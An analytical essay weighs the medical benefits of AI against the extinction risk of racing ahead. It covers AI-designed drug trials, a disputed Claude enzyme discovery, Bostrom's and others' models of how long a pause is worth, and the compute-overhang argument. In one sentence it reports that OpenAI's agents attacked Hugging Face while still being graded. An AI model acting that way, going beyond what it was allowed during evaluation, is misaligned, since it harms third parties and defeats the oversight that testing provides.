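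Mathematics has moved fastest. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, because researchers have to give a drug to people and wait to find out whether it works. Mowshowitz also reports in *AI #191* that 58 per cent of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, a figure he thinks is far too low. Even if he is right, such a discovery could take many years to affect death rates.

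### AI-designed drugs in trials

New drugs normally go through three phases of trials. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 tests up to several hundred patients for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000. No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, writes that few such drugs have reached trials. The ones that have reached trials tend to do better than other drugs in phase 1, but this advantage may not last into later phases.

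| Drug and condition | What AI contributed | Stage | Outcome so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Machine learning, with physics simulation, to assess possible molecules | Phase 3 complete, FDA reviewing | Clear or almost clear skin in 69–71% of patients, against 11–13% on placebo | AIAIAI.FYI |
| Rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) | Both the protein to attack and the molecule | Phase 3 since September 2026 | In phase 2a, lung capacity rose by 98.4 mL on the top dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo | AIAIAI.FYI |
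| GB-0895, for severe asthma | Optimising an antibody | Phase 3 | Main results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 | AIAIAI.FYI |
| VRG50635, for ALS (a fatal nerve disease) | Identifying the candidate | Early-stage trial | Failed to advance | Bilodeau |

Takeda's zasocitinib has the strongest results. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that 61.3 and 51.9 per cent of patients in two trials improved by at least 90 per cent on a standard psoriasis score, against about 16 per cent on apremilast, an older pill. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports Takeda's claim that the drug also cleared patients' skin completely more than 2.5 times as often as an approved rival. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

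But zasocitinib is weak evidence that AI will save many lives. Psoriasis is rarely fatal, and the head of research at Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, rejects the label "first AI-approved drug" for a compound identified in 2020. The drug's timeline is more informative, because it shows that even for a drug that works well, about seven years will have passed between finding the compound and the regulator's decision.

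Rentosertib is a better test of what AI can do, because AI chose the target as well as the molecule. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, reports that getting from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical testing took 18 months instead of the usual three to four years. The phase 2a trial enrolled only 71 people and gave the drug for only 12 weeks, so its results could easily look worse in a larger group. The phase 3 trial will treat about 320 patients for a year each, and its main results are due in October 2029.

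There is also a first, faint sign that the drug may slow ageing. NDTV Profit's *AI-Generated Drug Shows Early Signs Of Slowing Aging* reports that the drug's maker, Insilico Medicine, later analysed blood samples from the trial with six "ageing clocks", models that estimate a person's biological age from proteins in the blood. By this measure, patients on the drug were roughly 2.6 to 6.2 years younger than those on placebo. However, the patients were few and seriously ill, the trial was not designed to study ageing, and scientists disagree about whether the clocks predict how long people will live. The effect was also strongest around the fourth week, which slightly weakens the claim that the drug slows a process that takes decades.

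### The disputed enzyme discovery

AI has made more progress in the laboratory than in the clinic, though its best-publicised discovery is contested. Anthropic announced that discovery on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), saying that Claude had worked with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, some 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR.

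*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the system occurs in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats are highly active during infection, but nobody knows what they do. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. No peer-reviewed journal has published the results.

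Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent PhD graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. He had put drafts and analyses into his private Claude account. He thinks the model may have learned from his work, though he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking it. He considers it more likely that Anthropic's scientists knew more and guided the search more closely than "autonomous discovery" suggests. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports a claim from Copenhagen that a team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work.

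If Mestre is right, the agents mostly repeated in a day what a few people had already found. That would still be useful, since Anthropic says an experienced scientist needs weeks or months for this kind of search. But it would also mean that people would eventually make some discoveries without AI, in which case AI saves only the lives that depend on having them sooner. Either way, noticing a pattern is an early step. Regulators approved the first CRISPR-based medicine in 2023, about a decade after scientists recognised CRISPR as an editing tool.

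### Why a discovery takes years to save lives

Most drug candidates fail. According to rounded FDA figures reproduced by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70 per cent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 per cent of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of those pass phase 3, which implies that only 6 or 7 in every 100 pass all three. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* gives a higher approval rate, about 12 per cent, and reports that it has changed little in decades. According to Bilodeau, developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion.

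Long trials don't show that slowing AI would cause few deaths, though people often take them as proof of it. If every discovery needs ten years of trials, a discovery made a year late still reaches patients a year late. The delay causes as many deaths as it would without the trials, but they come ten years later.

The need for clinical trials reduces the benefits lost to a slowdown only if promising molecules are already waiting to be tested. If hospitals, volunteers and money limit how many trials can run at once, extra molecules from a stronger AI would have joined that queue, so patients lose little if those molecules turn up late. There is some evidence of such a queue. KSL cites a McKinsey report that investment in AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure. Most of it currently goes into areas such as designing molecules, while the industry's main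 bottleneck is proving that they work.

A stronger AI might still help with the queue by predicting which drugs will fail. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, runs simulated trials on virtual patients and gave Reuters its predictions for several real trials before the results were known. It has been right five times out of six so far. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in nine, so the record is encouraging but far from conclusive.

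Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, and measuring a small benefit takes a very large study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks a drug that works really well could go from start to finish in about a year. This argument is good for infections and some cancers, but much weaker for diseases that develop slowly. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's cannot finish until enough people in the placebo group have fallen ill, however good the drug is. Amodei accepts that treatments for ageing have this problem, and hopes that reliable measures of biological age would let researchers see results sooner. The clocks used on rentosertib are an early attempt at such a measure.

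After approval, someone still has to make the treatment and get it to patients. Factories can make pills by the million, but technicians usually make each dose of CAR-T therapy, which reprograms immune cells to attack cancer, from the patient's own cells. Getting a treatment to everyone who needs it can take even longer. Antibiotics have been able to cure tuberculosis for more than half a century, yet the disease still kills over a million people a year. Amodei rightly points out that people generally use new medicines once they exist, but he also says that eradicating infectious disease everywhere depends on poverty and inequality. A cure that reaches only rich countries would prevent a much smaller share of those 170,000 daily deaths.

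### How much could today's models still do?

Scientists would keep today's models during a slowdown at the frontier. Rodriguez (2026), writing for 80,000 Hours, argues that people are nowhere near making the most of these models, and that the models alone could still transform science and medicine. She doesn't estimate by how much, but evidence from laboratories supports her. Anthropic's agents used an existing model to search for enzymes. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude can design protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target, as well as leading human experts or better. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5, a generally available model, can help with routine work in analytical chemistry. These are a company's tests of its own product, which is a reason to discount them somewhat.

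The slowness of drug development also supports this reply. The FDA is only now reviewing a compound identified in 2020, and researchers will probably spend much of the next decade testing what the models of 2026 produce. Anthropic has started searching for drugs against neglected diseases, but R&D World reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, a leader of its life sciences work, did not say what the company would do with any promising candidates. For those diseases, funding for trials may be more urgent than a better model.

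The strength of the reply depends on the design of the slowdown. A limit on the size of training runs leaves existing chips free for scientists to use, but a limit on making or selling chips would also make today's models more expensive to run, which would stop some research.

Critics of a slowdown can answer that today's models can't deliver the largest gains. The treatments Bostrom describes, such as regrowing the neurons lost to Alzheimer's or restoring old people to youthful health, depend on superintelligence. Amodei's compressed century begins only once powerful AI exists. If most of the benefit comes from reversing ageing, nearly all of it depends on systems that nobody has built.

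They are right about that, but it makes the size of the benefit much harder to establish than it is for today's models, for which there are at least some results to examine. Amodei notes that some turtles live for 200 years and that existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. That is a reason to think human lifespan could increase, but not evidence that a more capable AI would find the treatment within a decade. He concedes there is no guarantee that people can live as long as they want.

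### A worked example

This estimate assumes a one-year halt to frontier development that leaves existing models in use. The number of deaths per day is reasonably certain, but the other three factors each need a low and a high value, which are judgements rather than measurements.

| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per day | 170,000 | 170,000 | 1 |
| Share that advanced AI could prevent | 5% | 80% | 16 |
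| Share of that benefit needing stronger systems | 30% | 90% | 3 |
| Time by which the benefit is postponed | 3 months | 12 months | 4 |
| Deaths from the slowdown | about 230,000 | about 45 million | about 190 |

The low values apply if AI improves drugs for particular diseases, today's models can do most of that work, and new drugs would have to queue for trials anyway, so that most of the halt wouldn't delay treatment. The high values apply if AI's benefits would be close to Amodei's forecast and each month of the halt makes patients wait a month longer.

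The share of deaths that advanced AI could prevent contributes most to the gap between the low and high estimates. Settling that share alone would leave the high estimate 12 times the low one, whereas settling only the length of the delay would leave it 48 times as high. The two shares also tend to rise together, because someone who expects AI to cure ageing will usually think this requires much stronger systems. Two well-informed people can therefore easily end up near opposite ends of the range. Counting years of life instead of deaths would push them further apart. A count of deaths also omits relief from illnesses that rarely kill and the value of scientific knowledge itself.

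Approval of zasocitinib would hardly narrow the range. It would be more useful to know whether drugs aimed at AI-chosen targets pass phase 2 clearly more often than the usual one in three, because phase 2 is where researchers first learn whether they have understood the disease.

Lifland estimated that Anthropic's postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. If medical benefits slip by as much, the same shares give between 6,000 and 300,000 additional deaths. The first year of a worldwide ban that delayed the benefits day for day would add between 0.9 million and 45 million deaths. Multiplying those figures by fifty would overstate the deaths from a fifty-year ban, because ordinary medicine and today's models would achieve part of the benefit in the meantime.

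## Work out how long a delay is worth its cost

The deaths from a slowdown have to be weighed against the lives it may save by preventing an AI catastrophe. Since most proposals are for a delay, not a permanent ban, the useful comparison is between what people lose by waiting a little longer and how much danger the extra wait removes. Several writers have modeled this choice mathematically. Bostrom's models are the most detailed, and they shocked some readers who knew him mainly for his warnings about human extinction.

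### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He uses his averages of 40 remaining years without it and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The threshold is so high because success is assumed to make life 35 times longer, and a one-in-35 chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 40 years.

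The limit would be about 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, and below 5 per cent if it added two. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends almost entirely on superintelligence curing ageing, which is the least certain of the medical benefits people hope for. Bostrom replied to critics that he meant only that taking a 97 per cent risk would raise life expectancy on these assumptions, not that the risk was acceptable.

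### When waiting stops being worthwhile

In Bostrom's second model, people can wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. The risk falls by a fixed fraction each year, and in the meantime people go on dying at a constant rate. The wait that gives the highest life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

The symbols mean the following:

- t* is the best wait, in years.
- p₀ is the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if somebody launched it today.
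- m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence. Bostrom uses 1/40, which gives an average of 40 more years.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- r measures how fast safety improves. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, then r = −ln(1 − g).
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105 and the expression in brackets is 5.37 × p₀. For an initial risk of 5 per cent this is 0.27, so people should launch at once. An initial risk of 20 per cent gives 1.07 and a wait of about 8 months, and 50 per cent gives 2.68 and a wait of a little over 9 years.

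The formula is easier to understand as a rule for when to stop waiting. If launching has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, another year of safety work removes about 5 percentage points of that risk. During that year 2.5 per cent of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the delay reduces survival by only about 1.25 points. As the risk falls, each year of work removes less of it, and more of the people who die waiting would have survived a launch. The gain and the loss are equal when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent, so the best plan in this model is to launch with that chance of killing everyone, however high the risk was to begin with.

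How long a delay is worth its cost depends heavily on how fast safety work progresses. The waits in this table are Bostrom's, and the last column follows from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait from 5% risk | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
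| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

When safety progress is fast, no long delay is needed. When it is very slow, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls, and in the model, launching is the better choice even at a risk of 50 per cent. Long delays make sense when the risk is high and progress is slow but steady.

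The table also helps explain the dispute between Amodei and Lifland. Someone who thinks the risk is 20 per cent and that a year of work would halve it should want to wait between two and three years, which is close to Amodei's extra year or two. Someone who thinks the risk is 80 per cent and falls by a tenth each year should want to wait nearly 14 years, which is more like Lifland's position. Neither man has endorsed these figures, but they show that people can agree on the method and still want very different policies.

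The model's constant death rate is a serious weakness. At 2.5 per cent a year, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die annually, but the actual figure is 62 million. The model gets the average remaining lifespan right but spreads the deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die several decades from now. It therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. With the actual death rate, and the risk still falling by 10 per cent a year, it would be worth waiting until the risk fell to about 6 per cent, rather than 19 per cent, though that threshold would rise as the people now alive grew older.

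### Impatience and caution

Some people care less about a benefit the later it comes, even if they are sure to receive it. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, usually 3 per cent a year. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years now, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. The limit on acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice then falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, discounting raises the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years.

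Impatience can also be a reason to hurry. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. In that case, if the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is 6.7 years at a 3 per cent discount rate and 5.7 years at 5 per cent.

Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin toss in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them immediately. He allows for this caution by making each additional year of life worth slightly less than the one before. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best wait then rises from 6.7 years to 8.4, but even someone this cautious would launch at a risk of about 21 per cent. The rate at which extra years lose value is an estimate from health economics, and nobody knows whether it holds for lives that last centuries.

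### Why Bostrom prefers a late pause

These models assume that superintelligence is ready to launch today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a later version, which separates the years before anybody can build the system from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after the system exists, because they can then test it directly and use it to help. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and 2 per cent a year after that.

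On this schedule, the first 16 months remove nearly half of the risk. The next five years, at 5 per cent a year, remove less than a quarter of what is left. The best pause is therefore usually short. For a system that is five years away, with a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety improving by 5 per cent a year until it arrives, the best pause is about 9 months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it is 16 months. A more dangerous world would shorten the pause. If the death rate doubled once such systems existed, for example because weaker AI had helped people make biological weapons, the 9-month pause would shrink to less than 4 months.

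Bostrom also considers the case where people could make the system arrive sooner. If the starting risk is 20 per cent, the best plan is to skip the five years of slow progress, build the system at once and then pause for 16 months. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then be ready to slow down before they deploy it at full scale.

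There is a case for pausing late. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023, that the models were too weak to be worth studying, relies on the same idea. But Bostrom's numbers come from assumptions about how safety research will go. Pauses of 3.6 months and 16 months recur in his results because he assumes that safety progress slows down at those points. Someone who expected safety research to need ten years of steady work would get a different answer.

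The model also puts all of the AI catastrophe risk at the moment of launch, so it treats studying a finished superintelligence as safe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while software was still grading them, which suggests that a dangerous system can do damage before anyone deploys it. A late pause is also useful only if the developer has a long enough lead to take it. Bostrom thinks the front-runner's lead is currently a few months, which would barely cover the shorter pauses he recommends.

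A fixed pause also ignores what researchers learn during it. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, the system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent. Researchers run a test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing equals the remaining risk. There is reason to wait longer after repeated failures and to launch sooner after repeated passes.

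Testing can make the launch earlier or later. In one scenario, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the average risk. In another, it delays the launch from 1.5 years to 3.0 and reduces the average risk from 15.1 per cent to 11.5. The overall gain is at most 3.6 per cent, though the tests are crude and can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. A slowdown that responds to test results does at least as well as a fixed one in every scenario, provided the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

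### How much depends on curing ageing

Some critics regard the figure of 1,400 years of remaining life as arbitrary. It matters a lot in the now-or-never choice but has little effect on the timing. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, replacing 1,400 years with a million would raise the risk at which people should launch only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life only to 60 years, that threshold would fall to 6.4 per cent, and the best wait from a 50 per cent risk would double to more than 19 years. The timing therefore depends more on whether superintelligence would cure ageing than on how long people would live afterwards.

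Ordinary medicine, perhaps with help from today's AI, may also lengthen lives. If it raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, people would have less to fear from waiting. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best delay would grow from 8 months to 4 years. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could justify much longer delays, but he treats it as a special case and doesn't estimate how likely it is. His case for hurrying to build stronger models gets weaker the more existing ones can do for medicine.

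Some people think that a life of about seventy years is enough and that more adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and agrees that accepting it would make the best delay significantly longer. He rejects the view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would have given up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they want another thousand years.

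### Who gains and who takes the risk

An average can hide large conflicts between people. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a best wait of about 4 months for someone with 10 years left and about 14 years for someone with 70 years left. Bostrom argues that the best launch date would be earlier if policy gave extra weight to people who are worse off, partly because the old and the sick are less able to wait for better odds, but he does not say that policy should do this. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since people worry about both their grandchildren and their grandparents.

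His calculations also assume that everyone who survives gets the longer life. Suppose only half could afford it, and the rest lived another 40 years on average. The average after a successful launch would be 720 years, so launching now would still beat never launching at any risk below 94 per cent. But half of humanity would face that risk for no benefit. The average doesn't reflect this unfairness, which a government could hardly ignore.

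The most serious objection concerns people who do not exist yet. In Bostrom's model, a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 20 per cent of people. Most people would consider the first worse, because it might leave nobody to have children or to remember the dead. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

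Even a modest concern for the future can more than double the delay worth accepting. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and people are willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make extinction less likely. They could then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9 and launch at a risk of about 6 per cent instead of 19. Life expectancy changes very little if the launch is a few years before or after the model's best date, so waiting longer can add a lot of safety for a small loss of life expectancy.

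Bostrom has replied that he doesn't think only existing people matter. He wanted to work out what one reasonable moral view implies, so that people could combine it with others. He added that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. This is true, but a government only has to give future people some weight to reject a one-in-five chance of extinction, and governments that plan to store nuclear waste safely for centuries evidently give them some.

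In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He argues that nobody should take such a risk without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He concedes that requiring everybody's consent would be a bit much, since it would amount to a ban. His objection exposes a flaw in Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, because a surgical patient decides for herself, whereas a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone.

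Häggström also doubts that people have the preferences the model assumes. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and the answer might well depend on whether the person was 25 and healthy or 75 and ill. Consent is also a problem for a worldwide ban, because dying patients have not agreed to one. A majority vote would settle who gets to decide, but it would not make the outcome fair to the people who lose.

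### Counting extinction instead of individual deaths

A much shorter analysis, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), leaves out the ordinary deaths that dominate Bostrom's results. Binder assumes that all that matters is whether humanity survives and ends up with a superintelligence that does what people want. Waiting is risky because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity first.

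If b is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and r is the fraction by which the risk from AI falls each year, people should wait until the AI risk has fallen to b/(b + r). With b at 0.1 per cent and r at a tenth, that threshold is about 1 per cent. Bostrom's threshold is nearly the same, at (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The main difference is that Binder uses the chance that humanity dies out this year, while Bostrom uses the chance that a person dies this year.

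| Initial risk from AI | Best wait if ordinary deaths count (Bostrom) | Best wait if only extinction counts (Binder) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |

Both columns are based on the risk falling by 10 per cent a year, so they differ only in what counts as a loss. The 0.1 per cent is only an illustration, and a higher figure would shorten the waits in the last column. At 1 per cent a year, for example, people should launch once the AI risk has fallen to about 9 per cent.

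Binder was surprised how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept higher risks. A government that feared destruction in a war might use a much higher b than humanity as a whole should. If a new safety technique then reduced the risk from 12 per cent to 5, that government could decide to launch even though humanity would do better to keep waiting.

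*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a simpler rule: delay tends to reduce total extinction risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and to increase it otherwise. This is a reasonable first check, but it leaves out how quickly researchers can reduce the risk from AI. There is good reason to wait if they could remove a small risk in six months, but none if nobody knows how to reduce a large one.

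In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked almost the opposite question, which is how long people should let AI run before they stop it. In his basic model, AI makes people richer every year but also has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. He found that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people grow richer.

Suppose, for example, that AI increases consumption by 10 per cent a year, carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI is then worth the risk, because they gain 10 per cent of a year's consumption and lose, on average, 6 per cent. As they grow richer, staying alive matters more to them relative to further wealth. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

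If an extra pound is worth half as much to somebody twice as rich, they should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have faced a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If it is worth a quarter as much, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have faced a risk of about 4 per cent. Economists consider both assumptions plausible. So if AI's only benefit were greater wealth, many people should accept very little risk for it. Bostrom notes that in Jones's model the acceptable risk rises greatly once AI also makes people live longer. This is another reason why so much depends on the medical forecasts.

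### Why this is a trade-off and not paralysis

Each of these models leaves at least one option open. Given the risk, the rate of progress and what is lost by waiting, it produces an answer, which is sometimes "launch now" and sometimes "never". The paralysis objection therefore doesn't apply to a slowdown defended with such a model, though critics can still dispute the numbers.

The numbers are uncertain enough to support almost any delay from nothing to several decades, but we may not need to settle them to judge a particular proposal. Suppose that in Bostrom's basic model, a one-year pause reduces the risk by a tenth. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the pause is a mistake, because it reduces average life expectancy from 1,330 years to 1,305. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the pause raises life expectancy from 700 years to 752. Someone who can't tell which is true should average the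 two risks, weighted by how likely each seems, and support the pause if the average is above about 20 per cent. That threshold is high, but it would fall if we corrected Bostrom's exaggerated death rate or gave weight to future generations.

A permanent ban is much harder to justify. In Bostrom's model, with a 50 per cent risk, people have an average of 40 years left if AI is never launched, instead of 700. Binder's model also rules out a permanent ban if the background risk never falls below some minimum, because humanity would then eventually die of something else. Both models can support a ban that ends when the risk is low enough, even if that takes decades, so it matters a good deal whether a proposal includes a condition for ending the ban.

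All of this assumes that the risk falls while people wait. The risk could rise if a pause let chips pile up and then enable a sudden jump in capability, or if it moved the work to less careful developers. Then r would be negative, and no temporary delay would be worthwhile.

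## Check whether a pause would store up a sudden jump in capability

The fear that a pause would create a compute overhang was already common in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's summary of a debate on pausing, lists the overhang first among the reasons a six-month pause could leave the world worse off. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that capabilities could jump "almost overnight" when a pause ends, and that the longer the pause, the larger the jump could be.

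### How the jump builds up

Take a ban on training any model larger than today's, with nothing else restricted.

1. Developers stop training larger models.
2. Chip production continues, and companies install the new chips in data centres.
3. Researchers improve their methods, so the same amount of compute (the calculation that goes into a model) produces a better model.
4. The ban ends, and a developer trains a model with all the new chips and all the new methods.

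Suppose compute doubles every six months and methods improve threefold each year, so that a given result needs a third as much compute as it did the year before. After a one-year pause, developers would have 4 times the compute, and each unit would achieve three times as much, making their effective compute 12 times higher. If the pause also froze chips and methods, it would not store up a jump.

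| Length of pause | Growth if only chips accumulate | Growth if chips and methods accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 3.5 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 12 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | 144 times |

Anthropic's delay of pre-training from November to January is about as long as the shortest pause in the table, so it could store up a factor of 1.5 at most. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, and Amodei hopes for up to two years of extra time.

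A year of uninterrupted growth would also have raised effective compute 12-fold. So even a full overhang only brings developers to where they would have been without the pause, though it does so suddenly. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes this full catch-up as one extreme. At the other extreme, progress resumes at its old rate, and a one-year pause makes every later model a year late. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

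A critic of a single pause therefore can't claim both a full overhang and the high end of the estimate of deaths from a one-year halt, which assumed that every benefit slipped by a full year, because a larger overhang means a shorter delay. If developers catch up at once when the pause ends, a medical discovery due in its eleventh month comes about a month late, and most of those due afterwards come roughly on time.

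### How fast compute and methods grow

The growth rates in this example are assumptions, but reasonable ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) also assumes that compute doubles every six months, roughly the rate at which training compute has grown since the early 2010s. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of 4.1 times a year for notable models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, suggests in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that the leading companies could raise training compute fivefold a year for another year or two.

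Estimates of how fast methods improve vary more. Gundlach and colleagues get a factor of 2.1 a year from their own experiments and extrapolations, while an earlier study of hundreds of language models found 2.8. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5. Combining the lowest figures for compute and methods gives a one-year overhang of about 9 times, and combining the highest gives about 18, so 12 is a fair middle value if both keep growing at these rates.

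The practical effect of 12 times the effective compute is harder to estimate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete about half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs for them. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, slightly more than tripling each year. At that rate, a full one-year overhang would take agents from one-day tasks to tasks of about three days in a single step. METR has since measured faster growth, so the step could well be larger now.

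### Would companies keep buying chips?

Some people may expect chips to improve during a pause regardless of what investors do. One reader, replying to a post against the overhang argument, imagined three new generations of chips arriving during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, so that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute by the end.

The actual trend is much slower. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows by about 1.3 times a year, or 2.2 times over three years. If total compute grows fourfold a year, the rest of that growth has to come mainly from companies spending about three times as much each year. The size of an overhang therefore depends largely on whether investors keep raising their spending during a pause, when nobody is allowed to use the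 chips for a larger training run.

Suppose companies keep spending as much on chips as they did in the year before the pause. If their stock of chips quadrupled that year, three-quarters of it was added then. The same money now buys 1.3 times as much, so the stock roughly doubles during the pause instead of quadrupling. If companies stop buying altogether, it doesn't grow at all.

Companies would probably keep buying chips for a while. Customers pay to use existing models, which run on the same kinds of chips, and companies will already have ordered many of the chips due in the next year. Better methods might not reduce demand either. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* reports that such progress has coincided with rapidly rising investment in computers for training and running AI.

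But that evidence comes from years when better methods also led to stronger models, which they would not do during a pause. AI Impacts points out that AI progress attracts money and talent, partly through revenue and partly through the promise of greater capabilities, so stopping progress should reduce both. According to Epoch AI, uncertainty about returns already keeps investors from putting everything they have into compute. A ban with no end date would make those returns much more uncertain.

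A short pause would therefore barely affect chip purchases, but few chips would accumulate during it. More could accumulate during a long pause, but investors would also have more reason to cut back, so the factor of 144 for two years is probably too high. If a long pause ended investment for good, as some critics fear, there would be hardly any new chips to cause a jump.

### Does progress in methods need large training runs?

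If researchers can improve methods only by training large models, a ban on large training runs would slow that part of the overhang too. Gundlach and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained small language models with and without various improvements. Many of the improvements, even taken together, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10.

One change, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, mattered far more at larger scale. Nearly all current language models are Transformers. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer, and to reach a more demanding level it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute gives the early Transformer an advantage of about 350-fold. That is a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the study had only about 29 million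 parameters, or adjustable numbers, and leading models have many billions. The study also doesn't cover methods developed after 2023.

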